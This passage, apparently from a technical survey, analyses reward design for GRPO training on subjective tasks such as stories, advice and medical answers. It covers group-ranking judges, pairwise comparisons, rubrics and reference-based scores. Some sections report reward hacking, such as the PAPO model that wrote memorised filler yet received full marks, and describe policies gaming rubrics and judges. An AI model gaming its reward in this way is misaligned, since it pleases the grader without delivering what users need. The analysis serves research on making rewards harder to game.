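A judge can also read all the responses together and rank them in a single call. *GRRM* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) does this for machine translation. Its Group Relative Reward Model compares the candidates in writing, ranks them and gives each a score consistent with the ranking. The researchers argue that a judge that sees one translation at a time may accept a fluent mistake that would be obvious beside a correct version.

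The general-purpose models Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-R1 put more pairs of translations in the right order when given a group of up to four than when given one at a time. Averaged over six sets, the share of correctly ordered pairs rose from 56.2% to 70.1% for Gemini-2.5-Pro and from 51.7% to 67.7% for DeepSeek-R1.

Part of this rise comes from how ties are counted. A pair counts as correct only if the judge's scores rank the two translations the same way the reference scores do, so a tie is an error unless the reference scores are also tied. Judges that score translations separately often give several of them the maximum score. Such a tie also hurts GRPO, because those translations get equal advantages, but this is a different failure from preferring the worse translation.

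The largest improvement was on a set of idioms, slang and specialist terms, where Gemini-2.5-Pro went from 51.3% to 88.9%. Its average on the other five sets rose from 57.2% to 66.4%. Those five are probably the better guide for GRPO, because each pair in the first set contained an expert's translation and a model's, while a GRPO group contains only the policy's own translations.

Yang and colleagues also used judgements by Gemini-2.5-Pro to train two 7-billion-parameter models, their group judge and an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model that scores translations separately. The group judge averaged 64.4% and the reward model 62.1%, but without the set of idioms and slang, the averages were 62.5% and 62.8%. Seeing the whole group evidently helps a judge that would otherwise give equal scores. It adds little for a reward model that has already learned from comparisons and outputs decimals,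 except where the translation is hard.

Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, use one-pass ranking for questions about images that have a correct answer. A program first checks the answers, and a judge then ranks only the correct responses by the quality of their reasoning. The judge may place several responses in the same tier. If a response ranks above b of the n correct ones and ties with c others, its raw score is

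(b + c/2) / (n − 1)

The program subtracts the average of these scores from each one and adds the result to the reward for a correct answer. If one of five correct responses is clearly best, three are tied in the middle and one is clearly worst, they receive +0.5, 0, 0, 0 and −0.5. If the judge finds all five equally good, each receives 0, and the ranking does not affect the update. GOPO and ArenaRL cannot produce such a tie, because both always spread a group over the full range of ranks.

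After training with this reward, 54.7% of the model's responses had both a correct answer and reasoning that supported it. The figure was 52.3% when the same judge scored each response separately and 47.4% when the reward depended only on the answer. The variance of repeated scores was also lower with group ranking, at 0.016 instead of 0.026. Showing that ranking is more reliable would require comparing each variance with how far that method's scores differ between good and bad reasoning. The task is also only partly subjective, because an answer key removes the wrong responses before the judge evaluates the rest.

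### Order and ties

A pairwise judge can be biased by the order in which the two texts appear, a problem that a pointwise judge doesn't have. *Writing-Zero* used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to produce training examples for its judge, and Claude favoured the first text about 60% of the time. The paper's own judge at first favoured the second text, but further training brought the share of first-text choices close to 50%.

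A judge can pick the first text half the time overall and still decide by order alone. For example, it might always pick the first text on half of all prompts and always pick the second on the rest, regardless of quality. Showing each pair in both orders reveals this, as it did for the judges that Chen and colleagues tested.

Showing the judge both orders doubles the number of judge calls, and the method still needs a rule for when the two verdicts contradict each other. ArenaRL adds up the scores from both orders, which cancels the bias exactly if the judge simply adds half a point to whichever text comes first. A less regular bias leaves a small difference, and since a knockout must have a winner, that difference decides which text advances. When the verdicts contradict each other, PPR-GDE discards the pair, while BRPO gives the response −1 if its votes cover both orders.

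Under Pref-GRPO's formula, a tie gives neither image a win, so an image that ties with every other gets the same reward as one that always loses. Counting a tie as half a win for each side is fairer. A group in which everything ties then produces no update, which is right when readers are indifferent. For this to work, the judge has to return a tie when it can't distinguish two texts, which it can't do if the prompt demands a winner.

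Ranking a whole group at once makes it harder to check whether the order in which the texts are presented affects the result. Two texts have only two possible orders, but eight have 40,320, so a developer can only shuffle the group a few times and see whether the ranking changes. Length is also a limit, since sixteen research reports of 12,000 tokens each would require the judge to process 192,000 tokens at once.

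### Paying for the comparisons

These are the numbers of judgements for a group of 16, with each pair shown in one order.

| Method | Judgements | What each one covers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO or GOPO | 16 | One response |
| BRPO | 15 | A response and the random reference |
| ArenaRL | 30 | Two responses |
| Pref-GRPO | 120 | Two responses |
| Whole-group ranking | 1 | All 16 responses |

Large laboratories have adopted pairwise judging despite the extra computation it requires. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* report (2025) describes a model that ranks its own answers to open-ended prompts through pairwise comparisons. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* report (2025) describes a generative reward model that reasons about two responses and scores both. Comparing every pair of the 16 responses to each prompt would take 120 calls, so NVIDIA arranged the responses in a circle and compared each with the next, which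 takes 16.

When responses are compared in a circle, each one is compared only with its two neighbours. If the reward were the number of wins, an average story between two weak ones would earn a higher reward than a good story between two better ones. Scoring both responses in each comparison preserves some information about how good each one is, so the result depends less on the neighbours.

The right number of comparisons also depends on how much each response costs to generate. A travel plan that takes dozens of tool calls is expensive, so it makes sense to judge each one carefully. For a short poem, the same money might be better spent generating more poems and comparing each one less often.

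### Win rates that never rise

When the reward comes from comparisons within a group, developers can't use its average to track progress. Win rates within a group always average one half if ties count as half a win, and the average of evenly spaced ranks is also constant, so the training reward curve is flat whether the policy is improving, staying the same or getting worse.

Suppose readers prefer the ferry stories from step 100 to those from step 0 in 60% of comparisons, and prefer those from step 200 to those from step 100 equally often. The average reward is 0.5 at all three steps, because each story is compared only with others from the same step. The average would also be 0.5 if the stories grew longer and duller while the judge kept choosing the longest.

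GOPO partly avoids this problem because the reward model's raw scores can still be plotted over training. The curve shows how far the scores have moved, though it can mislead when the policy learns to exploit the reward model. Purely pairwise methods need a fixed opponent, such as saved responses from the policy before training or a set of baseline answers. Beating the previous version at each check is not enough, because preferences can be circular and the policy can end up back where it began.

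ArenaRL used fixed baseline plans in this way when training an 8-billion-parameter model without any example plans. On finding nearby places, the model's win rate against the baseline started at 0 and peaked at 71% after 160 steps, a rise that rewards within the group could not have shown.

A fixed opponent becomes less useful as the policy pulls ahead of it. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 3 points gives a win rate of 95%, and a lead of 4 gives 98%. Detecting that improvement takes several hundred comparisons, so the developer eventually has to choose a stronger opponent and measure the old one against it.

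## Do rubrics make a subjective task checkable?

A pairwise verdict shows which response a judge preferred, but not why. A rubric replaces "How good is this answer?" with a list of narrower questions, such as "Does it recommend a safe dose?" According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han et al., 2026), a judge should be able to check each criterion independently of the others. In the finest-grained rubrics, every criterion is a yes-or-no question.

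### From a checklist to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned such checklists into a training signal for GRPO. For each prompt, a strong language model reads a reference answer and writes 7 to 20 criteria. It labels each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, meaning a mistake to avoid. The policy then writes 16 responses, and a judge marks each response on each criterion. If c_j is 1 when a response meets criterion j and 0 when it does not, and w_j is the criterion's weight, the reward is

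r = Σ_j w_j·c_j / Σ_j w_j

The weights are 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. GRPO then compares the 16 rewards as usual. In a second version, the judge reads all the criteria and their labels, then gives the response one overall rating from 1 to 10. This avoids setting weights by hand, but how much each criterion counts then depends on the judge.

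One of the medical questions is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram patient with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The most heavily weighted criteria require the answer to use the correct formula, which gives 780 milliequivalents, and to recommend only about 150 at first. The judge doesn't have to work out the safe dose because it is written in the criterion.

Gunjal and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 medical questions and another on about 20,000 science questions. Training worked best when the judge used the rubric to give each response one overall rating. Compared with a judge that had no rubric, this produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Using the same rubric for every prompt worked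 less well than writing one for each prompt.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| What the training judge used | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A model's rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
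| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

A reference answer alone helped about as much as a rubric alone, and combining them helped most. Gunjal and colleagues describe even their weakest rubric as significantly better than rating against a reference answer, but the difference is only 0.3 points. GPT-4o-mini was both the training judge and the grader in the main comparison, so some of the HealthBench gain may be circular. The multiple-choice result is less exposed to this problem.

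### Who chooses the standard?

Consider again the person whose brother wants to borrow money. Suppose a rubric asks whether the reply suggests words the person could say, addresses the fear of losing the brother, and proposes a limit on lending. Four replies receive these marks:

| Reply | Suggests words | Addresses the fear | Proposes a limit | Score with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | Score with weights 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 |
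|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Group mean | | | | 0.55 | 0.575 |

Moving a tenth of the weight from the first criterion to the third puts reply A below the group average. Its advantage after spread normalisation changes from +0.17 to −0.29, although the reply and the judge's marks are the same. The rubric makes the standard explicit, but somebody still has to choose the criteria and weights, as somebody had to weigh the travellers' conflicting wishes.

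On average, the weights may matter less than this example suggests. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the importance labels from their medical rubrics, the score was 38.8%, compared with 37.2% with the full rubrics. If a good medical answer tends to meet most of the criteria, many sets of weights will put it above the average. Weights matter more when responses have different strengths, as replies A and C do.

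Rubrics can also include the wrong criteria. One science question in the same dataset is about the solubility of boric acid and the effect of "immulcifiers", apparently a garbled form of "emulsifiers". The reference answer is one sentence saying that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene. But the rubric gives a weight of 4 to explaining how immulcifiers change solubility, compared with 5 for the correct answer. A policy trained on this rubric would get more reward for confidently explaining a substance that doesn't exist than for pointing out the mistake.

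### Ties and criteria that everyone meets

Three equally weighted yes-or-no criteria allow only four different scores, so a group of eight responses must contain ties. Adding criteria or allowing partial credit separates more of them.

In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on a model that rewrites questions for a search system. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. The researchers turned these explanations into four weighted criteria, each marked 0, 1 or 2. A judge applied the criteria during training, and the researchers combined the judge's score with a measure of how well the search had worked.

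The scores differed in only 6.5% of groups with a simple reward of 0 or 1, but in 44% with the combined reward. With the combined reward, the two measures of search success also improved by up to 6% and 6.7%. More than half of the groups still produced no update because their scores were all the same. The extra variation came partly from the graded search score, so these figures do not show how much the rubric contributed.

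The simple reward was uninformative mainly because the task was easy. All eight rewrites failed in 18% of groups. If that figure comes from the same training conditions, all eight succeeded in about 75% of groups. A finer score can help in those groups only if the differences it measures matter to someone, and some of those differences may be random error.

A criterion that every response meets cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group mean, so only the remaining criteria determine the update. Suppose eight medical answers all meet every essential and important criterion, and four of them also meet an optional one with a weight of 0.3. Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives those four an advantage of +1 and the others −1, the same as if the criterion had been essential. If the optional criterion is "gives additional examples", the policy learns to write longer answers. This problem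 becomes more likely as training succeeds, because there are more groups in which every response meets all the important criteria. As with the small reward for brevity, skipping the division would keep the update small.

### Adding scores before or after normalising

Suppose a story's reward is the sum of a quality score and a check that it obeys the prompt's instructions. Half the stories pass the check, so that part has a standard deviation of 0.5. The quality scores are closer together, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the two parts are independent, the variance of their sum is

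0.5² + 0.05² = 0.2525

The check accounts for 99% of this variance, and the correlation between the advantage and the quality score is only 0.10. Even with equal weights, the part that varies more dominates the ranking.

The alternative is to normalise each part within the group and then add the results, which gives quality and obedience equal influence. *GDPO*, a 2026 method for training with several rewards, does this and then rescales the totals across the batch. In a group of two, ordinary GRPO gives advantages of +1 and −1 whether the better response wins on one criterion or on two. Before the final rescaling, separate normalisation gives +1 and −1 for a win on one criterion, and +2 and −2 for a win on two.

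Normalising the quality scores separately also enlarges any random error in them, so the method is most useful when each part is reliable but some parts vary more than others.

#### Correct answers and sound reasoning

*PAPO* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) separately normalised two scores for mathematics solutions, one from an answer key and one from a judge with a rubric. The judge scored reasoning 0 if it was fatally flawed, 0.5 if largely correct and 1 if fully correct.

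When the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the rubric score alone, its accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, first rose to 44.0%. The responses then grew longer and accuracy fell to 2.4%, while the training reward reached its maximum of 1.0. By the end, the model was writing memorised filler unrelated to the question, and the judge gave it full marks despite having the reference solution in its prompt.

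PAPO gives wrong answers no credit for their reasoning. It normalises the answer-key scores over the whole group, normalises the rubric scores only among the correct answers, and adds the two. Suppose four of eight answers are correct, two with reasoning scores of 1 and two with 0.5. The total advantage is +2 for each correct answer that scored 1, 0 for each that scored 0.5, and −1 for each wrong answer.

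This can penalize a correct answer with a minor flaw in its reasoning nearly as much as a wrong answer. If seven of eight answers are correct and six of those have a reasoning score of 1, the seventh, with a score of 0.5, gets an advantage of −2.07, while the wrong answer gets −2.65.

PAPO reached 51.3% on OlympiadBench, compared with a peak of 46.3% for training on the answer key alone and 46.7% for multiplying the answer and rubric scores. By Tan and colleagues' formulas, PAPO and multiplication give identical advantages when every answer in a group is correct, because the product then equals the rubric score. This conflicts with their explanation that PAPO did better than multiplication partly because it can keep learning from such groups. The two methods differ when some answers are wrong, in which case PAPO puts more weight on the quality of the reasoning. Across five models and six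 tests, PAPO beat the standard method in 28 of 30 comparisons.

None of these tests involved fiction or personal advice. A story has no answer key, so a developer would have to find another condition to check first.

### Good writing that breaks the instructions

Some writing prompts include conditions that a response either meets or fails. In *RLMR*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of an advertising slogan that must begin with X and contain no more than 15 words. Their writing reward model gave 9.0 to a slogan that broke these rules and 8.9 to one that followed them. This model was trained on human preferences and judged writing quality, while a second model checked whether each response obeyed all of the prompt's constraints.

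RLMR subtracts a penalty δ from every response that breaks a constraint. The penalty is just large enough to put all of them below the group's average. If n is the group size, k the number of violations, r_max the highest score among the violating responses, and γ the required distance below the average, then

δ = (n·r_max + n·γ − Σ_i r_i) / (n − k)

In the researchers' example, three responses score 8, 8 and 3, and only the second breaks a constraint. With γ set to 1, the penalty is (24 + 3 − 19)/2 = 4. The scores become 8, 4 and 3, with a mean of 5, so only the first response is above average. The third meets the constraints but is furthest below the average, so the method still penalises bad writing.

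It can also reward bad writing. Suppose seven excellent stories score 8 but slightly exceed a word limit, and a poor story that respects the limit scores 2. With γ at 0.5, the penalty is 10. After spread normalisation, the poor story gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight. This is reasonable if the limit is strict, but not if the user would accept a few extra words.

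These are the results for a 32-billion-parameter model. ComplexBench, like IFEval, tests how well a model follows instructions.

| Training reward | WritingBench | ComplexBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 6.14 | 74.8% | 83.4% |
| Writing quality only | 7.05 | 68.4% | 80.4% |
| Constraints only | 5.73 | 83.9% | 82.8% |
| Average of the two | 7.13 | 73.9% | 84.0% |
| RLMR without group filtering | 7.34 | 77.8% | 87.1% |
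| RLMR | 7.93 | 79.0% | 86.7% |

Training on one kind of score worsened performance on the other, while RLMR improved both. But the full method also discards groups in which all the writing scores are very high, all are very low, or every response breaks a constraint. Without this filter, RLMR scored only 0.21 points higher than simple averaging on WritingBench. If the averaging run had no such filter, most of RLMR's advantage in writing quality came from the filter rather than the penalty.

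Human experts preferred RLMR's writing in 72.75% of pairwise comparisons. This is better evidence of writing quality than a score from another language model, but it doesn't separate the effect of the penalty from that of the filter either.

### Making a checklist harder to game

A policy can game a rubric by satisfying the judge on a criterion without giving the user what the criterion was meant to ensure. Weng and colleagues' program checks reduced random variation in the score. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses similar checks to limit gaming by models that answer questions about images. A program checks individual criteria wherever it can.

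Suppose a criterion requires the response to give the time on a clock in an image. A language model extracts the time from the response, and a program compares it with the correct time. The model isn't given the correct time, because it might copy that time when the response gives a wrong one or none. For criteria that a program can't check, a judge receives a written reference but not the image, because with the image it might work out the answer itself and give the response credit for something the response doesn't contain.

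The method also prevents optional criteria from making up for failures on essential ones. If a response fails one essential criterion, or only partly meets two, its reward is zero. Before applying this rule, the program spreads out the group's scores on each criterion. If three responses score 0.91, 0.95 and 0.99 on a criterion, all above the pass mark, their scores become 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

The two steps can interact badly. Suppose those are the scores on each of two essential criteria. The middle response, with 0.95 on both, now counts as only partly meeting them, so it gets no reward. It would have kept its reward in a group where every response scored 0.95.

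On 15 image-understanding tests, the method raised the average score by 0.8 to 1.7 points over training on the final answer alone. Yu and colleagues also report that program checks and hidden answers reduced the number of failed responses that received credit. These safeguards work less well for a story, because a program can check its length but not whether its ending feels earned.

When Moonshot's Kimi K2 compares its own open-ended answers, it uses a rubric that combines general criteria such as clarity, criteria that human annotators wrote for particular kinds of prompts, and rules against known forms of gaming. These rules forbid opening an answer with praise for the user or explaining why the answer is good. Moonshot also kept training the judging model on tasks with checkable answers, so that its standards would improve along with the policy.

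The Kimi K2 report acknowledges that its rubric may favour answers that sound confident even when a question is ambiguous, partly because it discourages disclaimers and hedging. For the question about the brother, such a rubric could penalise "I can't tell from this whether he will pay you back", which might be the most useful sentence in the reply.

### Changing the criteria during training

Another approach is to change the rubric before the policy learns to exploit it. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan et al., 2026) first trained models on a single criterion, such as plot coherence or character development. Performance on that criterion kept improving, but overall story quality peaked after about 100 steps and then declined.

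Their method, RcRL, therefore introduces a new criterion every 100 steps. The first is whether the story follows the prompt, and the thirteenth is whether it is original. The newest criterion gets half the total weight, and the earlier ones share the other half equally. With five criteria, for example, the fifth has a weight of 0.5 and the first four have 0.125 each.

The judge is a frozen copy of the model from before training. It compares every pair of stories in a group of eight on each active criterion, and a story's reward is its weighted average win rate. If the judge compares each pair once per criterion, it makes 28 comparisons per prompt at the start of training and 364 by the end.

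#### Can a model judge better than it writes?

RcRL relies on a model being better at recognising a good story than at writing one. Motwani and colleagues express the benefit as the average gain in quality from writing two responses and keeping the one that the judge prefers. The gain equals

E|Δ| × (q − 1/2)

where E|Δ| is the average difference in quality between two responses, and q is the judge's accuracy, with large differences counting more than small ones. If two stories typically differ by one point and q is 60%, choosing between them gains 0.1 points. The gain disappears if all the stories are equally good or if the judge is guessing, and it becomes negative if the judge usually prefers the worse story.

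The researchers also argue for judging criteria separately. In their model, an overall comparison based on K equally weighted criteria gives about 1/K² as much information about each criterion as a comparison on that criterion alone, or about 1/169 with 13 criteria.

But GRPO ultimately uses one number per response. Under the same assumptions, 13 independent overall comparisons would measure the total as precisely as one comparison on each of the 13 criteria. Judging the criteria separately does let the developer emphasise the newest one, as the curriculum requires.

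#### What the human readers compared

Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories without knowing which model wrote each story. They preferred RcRL's story 70.5% of the time, and all three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs. Any two of them agreed on roughly 80% of the pairs, while chance agreement would be about 58% given how often they chose RcRL. The annotators showed no significant preference for longer stories.

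This is strong evidence that training improved the stories, but it doesn't show that changing the criteria worked better than using a fixed rubric, because the comparison was only with the original 4-billion-parameter model. Motwani and colleagues relied on automatic judges to compare the two approaches. The fiction columns show how often GPT-5.2 preferred the trained model to the original, and the health columns show the improvement over the original.

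| Training method | FictionBench | Creative Writing v3 | HealthBench | HealthBench criteria confirmed by several doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, separate scores | 57.5% | 61.1% | +8.3% | +7.5% |
| Fixed rubric, pairwise comparisons | 69.6% | 68.2% | not reported | not reported |
| Changing criteria, separate scores | 55.7% | 61.4% | +13.4% | +23.9% |
| Changing criteria, pairwise comparisons | 73.9% | 69.3% | +14.6% | +25.4% |

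In fiction, most of the gain came from pairwise comparison. With comparisons already in use, changing the criteria added 4.3 points on one benchmark and 1.1 on the other. Each FictionBench run uses only 40 pairs of stories, judged seven times each, so a difference of four points could be due to chance. Three runs that introduced the criteria in random orders scored 73.9%, 79.6% and 81.0%, as good as or better than the planned order. Changing the criteria had a clearer advantage on a Creative Writing v3 rating that also counts the size of each win, scoring 1,577 against 1,195.

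In health, changing the criteria produced most of the gain, and pairwise comparison added little. With separate scores, using the same 13 health criteria for every question worked about as well on the full benchmark as writing a rubric for each question (+13.4% against +13.5%). A general rubric is evidently not always as weak as it was in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments.

### Complete advice and dull stories

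Motwani and colleagues offer a reason the two subjects differ. A judge can answer "Does the response list all side effects of any suggested treatment?" about one response at a time. "Does the story have a clear plot structure?" has no such fixed standard, and most competent stories would get a yes. A judge comparing two stories can still pick the one with the clearer plot, which can separate stories that would otherwise tie.

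A rubric can capture most of what matters in a medical answer because many of the possible failures can be listed, such as a wrong dose, a missed warning sign or an invented test result. An answer that avoids all of them is usually good, even if its prose is plain. Physicians can add a criterion when they find a new kind of failure. A rubric is less complete when the right advice depends on what the patient values, as when a treatment would extend life but make it less comfortable.

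A ferry story can have a believable captain, a last crossing, the smell of diesel, natural dialogue and an ending that does not state its moral, and still be dull. If the rubric lists only these criteria and all eight stories in a group meet them, they all get full marks and GRPO gets no training signal from them, even if readers would much prefer one of the stories.

The developer could add "Is the story original?" to the rubric, as RcRL does at the end of its curriculum. But answering that question takes the same taste as choosing the better story without a rubric. Human annotators preferred RcRL's stories in 61.5% to 66.5% of comparisons on each of six qualities, including plot, coherence and creativity, and in 70.5% when judging the stories overall. Several small advantages may have added up to a clearer preference, or the annotators may have liked something outside the six qualities.

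## What else can train a model when no judge or rubric is trusted?

Even a detailed rubric leaves part of the judgement to taste, so some researchers score something narrower than overall quality, such as how closely a response resembles an existing text or how its answer compares with the other answers in the group. Others drop the group average and train on fixed pairs or chosen examples.

### Closeness to a reference text

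ROUGE measures how many words a response shares with a reference, which is an existing answer to the same prompt, and BERTScore compares their meanings. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) shows that such measures can give good and bad responses similar scores. In its example, the prompt asked for a 66-word appeal to save the television series *The Exorcist*. One model wrote 688 words, mostly about why a petition made no sense, and another wrote a 58-word appeal.

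| Scorer | 688-word response | 58-word response |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| BERTScore | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| General reward model, no reference | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| PrefBERT | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| Human rating, 1 to 5 | 1 | 4 |

If these two responses formed a GRPO group, BERTScore and the general reward model would both give the long one an advantage of +1.

PrefBERT, the researchers' own scorer, has 150 million parameters, about a twentieth as many as the general reward model. It reads the reference and the response together and outputs a score between 0 and 1. The researchers trained it on 19,000 responses rated from 1 to 5, rescaling each rating s to (s − 1)/4.

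Each scorer then served as the reward for training a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO, in groups of four responses, on questions and instructions. GPT-4 rated the PrefBERT policy and the general reward model's policy almost equally, at 3.98 and 3.99 out of 5. Human annotators gave them 3.36 and 2.55, compared with 3.21 for the model before training. The general reward model's policy averaged 710 words per response and PrefBERT's averaged 258, so GPT-4 may have favored length that people disliked.

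The human evidence has weaknesses. Four of the paper's authors rated the responses, although they didn't know which model had written which. PrefBERT's overall rating of 3.36 can't be an average of its ratings on the three datasets, which range from 3.5 to 3.6. Its gain over the untrained model is 0.15 if the overall rating is right and about 0.3 if the dataset ratings are.

PrefBERT is still a learned scorer, so a policy can exploit its biases. The share of responses with structured formatting rose from 29% to 81% during training. Annotators often found these responses easier to read, but the policy could also start using such formatting on prompts where it isn't appropriate.

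Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, remove the learned scorer from the training loop. Before training, GPT-4o-mini picks out the key points of a reference and the keywords that express each one. It also writes short programs that check features such as length and formatting. During training, a response's content score is its average over the M key points:

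content = (1/M) Σ_m LCS_m / max(n_m, n′_m)

Here n_m and n′_m are the numbers of keyword matches in the reference and the response, and LCS_m is the length of the longest sequence of keywords that appears in the same order in both. The reward is the average of this score and the style checks.

Suppose the reference describes the ferry's departure with the keywords "rope", "engine" and "horn", in that order. A story that mentions the engine, then the rope, then the horn scores 2/3 on this point. A story that conveys the departure through a passenger's face scores 0, however well it does so. Scoring each key point by its best match among up to three references allows some variety. Keywords work better for explanations, where the facts are mostly fixed, than for stories.

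### Making the real next chapter more predictable

A reference can also provide a reward without being compared directly with the model's output. Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, train a policy to plan the next chapter of a novel. The policy reasons about the previous chapter, a short synopsis of the next one, and summaries of the plot and characters, then writes a detailed plan. The reward depends on how well a frozen copy of the original model, given this plan, predicts the chapter that the author actually wrote.

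The measure is perplexity, which is low when the model gives each token of the real chapter a high probability. If x is the story information, a the plan and y the real chapter, the percentage improvement is

I = 100 × (1 − PPL(y given x and a) / PPL(y given x))

If the plan lowers perplexity from 12.0 to 11.82, I is 1.5. The reward is 0 when I is below 0.05, 0.5 when I is at least 0.05 but below 1, 0.9 when I is at least 1 but below 2, and 1 when I is 2 or more. These steps give some credit to small improvements early in training, when large ones are rare. Before training, the average plan made the chapter slightly harder to predict (I = −0.06).

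Gurung and Lapata took 1,004 training chapters from 30 books published in or after 2024. After GRPO, the frozen model wrote new chapters from the trained policy's plans. People who worked in creative writing preferred these chapters to those written without a plan in 76.5% of comparisons, and to those written from an untrained model's plans in 64.7%.

Each comparison used only 20 chapters, with one reader for each. The percentages match 13 and 11 wins out of 17, which would mean three ties in each comparison. If the two kinds of plan were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 6 would occur by chance about a third of the time. So the evidence that planning plus training helps is stronger than the evidence that training improved the plans.

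Gurung and Lapata also compared their measure with readers' choices. Over 60 comparisons, the rank correlation was 0.33, so plans that better predict the real chapter tend to produce chapters readers prefer, but the relationship is weak. The measure also doesn't reward a plan for good ideas the author didn't have. If the captain hands over her keys in the real chapter, a plan in which she sinks the ferry probably makes that chapter harder to predict, even if readers would have loved it.

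Later methods apply the idea to ordinary questions. *RLPR* (2025) rewards the policy according to the probability it gives each token of a reference answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) has the policy write an answer, then measures how likely the same model is to produce the reference answer after seeing the written answer. An answer that means the same as the reference should score high even if the wording differs. But for the person whose brother wants to borrow money, a reply that recommends refusing would probably score low if the reference recommends lending.

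The probability of a long reference is too small to be a useful reward. If a model gives each of 300 tokens a probability of 0.5, the whole text has a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁰, so every response in a group scores practically zero. Using log-probability avoids this. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared several versions and found that only rewards based on log-probability worked for both short and long answers. On long, unverifiable answers, however, the policy's reasoning stayed very short and training largely behaved like ordinary supervised training on the references, which removes much of the reason for using reinforcement learning.

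### Sounding like Jane Austen

A developer can also replace "write a better story" with a target that a program can measure. *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Bahja and colleagues, 2025) trains models to imitate Mark Twain, Jane Austen, Charles Dickens or Thomas Hardy. Its main scorer comes from authorship verification, the task of deciding whether the same person wrote two texts.

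The scorer turns each text into a list of numbers and measures how similar the lists are. Its training data included pairs of passages from different books by the same author, with a target similarity of 1, and pairs by different authors on the same subject, with a target of 0. Another model rewrote some of the sentences to create pairs with targets in between. Training changed the average similarity from 0.72 to 0.68 for passages by the same author, and from 0.66 to 0.27 for passages by different authors.

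For each prompt, the policy wrote 16 stories, and each story's reward was

r = 0.6·style + 0.3·content + 0.1·completeness

A language model judged the content, so the method relies less on a general judge but still needs one. The completeness score depended on the word count and on whether the story ended with "THE END". Suppose one complete ferry story scores 0.9 for style and 0.5 for content, and another scores 0.4 and 0.9. Their rewards are 0.79 and 0.61, so the update favours the closer imitation over the story with the higher content score, which is correct if the user asked for Austen's style.

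On new plots, the comparison model, GPT-oss-120B, had the highest average style score of the four untrained models for three of the authors, including Twain, and also for Austen.

| Author | GPT-oss-120B | Trained 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Jane Austen | 0.521 | 0.984 |
| Mark Twain | 0.663 | 0.962 |
| Thomas Hardy | 0.511 | 0.819 |
| Charles Dickens | 0.370 | 0.807 |

The same scorer provided both the training reward and these results, so the evaluation is circular. The researchers report no human readings. A score of 1 is the 75th percentile of similarity between real passages by the same author, so most such pairs would score lower. Yet the policy's imitation of Austen averages 0.984, which suggests that it exaggerates whatever features raise the score. The comparison is not exact, because the real pairs came from different books while the policy imitated a single one.

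Liu, Bahja and colleagues acknowledge that the scorer may still respond to vocabulary and subject matter as well as style. They also used only 50 plots, which can encourage the policy to repeat successful openings. With this scorer, a story beats GRPO's group average mainly by being more Austen-like than the others, although content and completeness also contribute smaller scores. The score doesn't measure whether readers want Austen-like stories, which the developer settled by choosing the task.

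*Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) changes the task even more by turning open-ended prompts into multiple-choice questions. A program can check the policy's choice, but choosing a good answer is a different skill from writing one.

### Answers that are more common than expected

Another source of reward is the group itself. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, use it against sycophancy, a model's tendency to change its answer to suit the user. They adapt the Bayesian truth serum, a 2004 method for scoring survey answers when nobody knows the truth. Each response gives an answer and predicts how the group's answers will divide. If response i gives answer a, its reward is

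r_i = log(x̄_a / ȳ_a) + Σ_k x̄_k·log(y_ik / x̄_k)

Here x̄_k is the share of the group that gives answer k, y_ik is response i's prediction of that share, and ȳ_k is the geometric mean of all the predictions. The first term is positive when an answer is more common than the group predicted. The second penalises inaccurate predictions.

Suppose 40% of a group answers "false" and 60% answers "true", but every response predicted 25% and 75%. Each "false" response gets log(0.40/0.25), or +0.47, for its answer, and each "true" response gets log(0.60/0.75), or −0.22. Every response also loses 0.05 for its prediction, so the rewards are +0.42 for "false" and −0.28 for "true". The minority answer gets the higher reward because it is more common than the responses predicted, whereas a majority vote would have rewarded "true".

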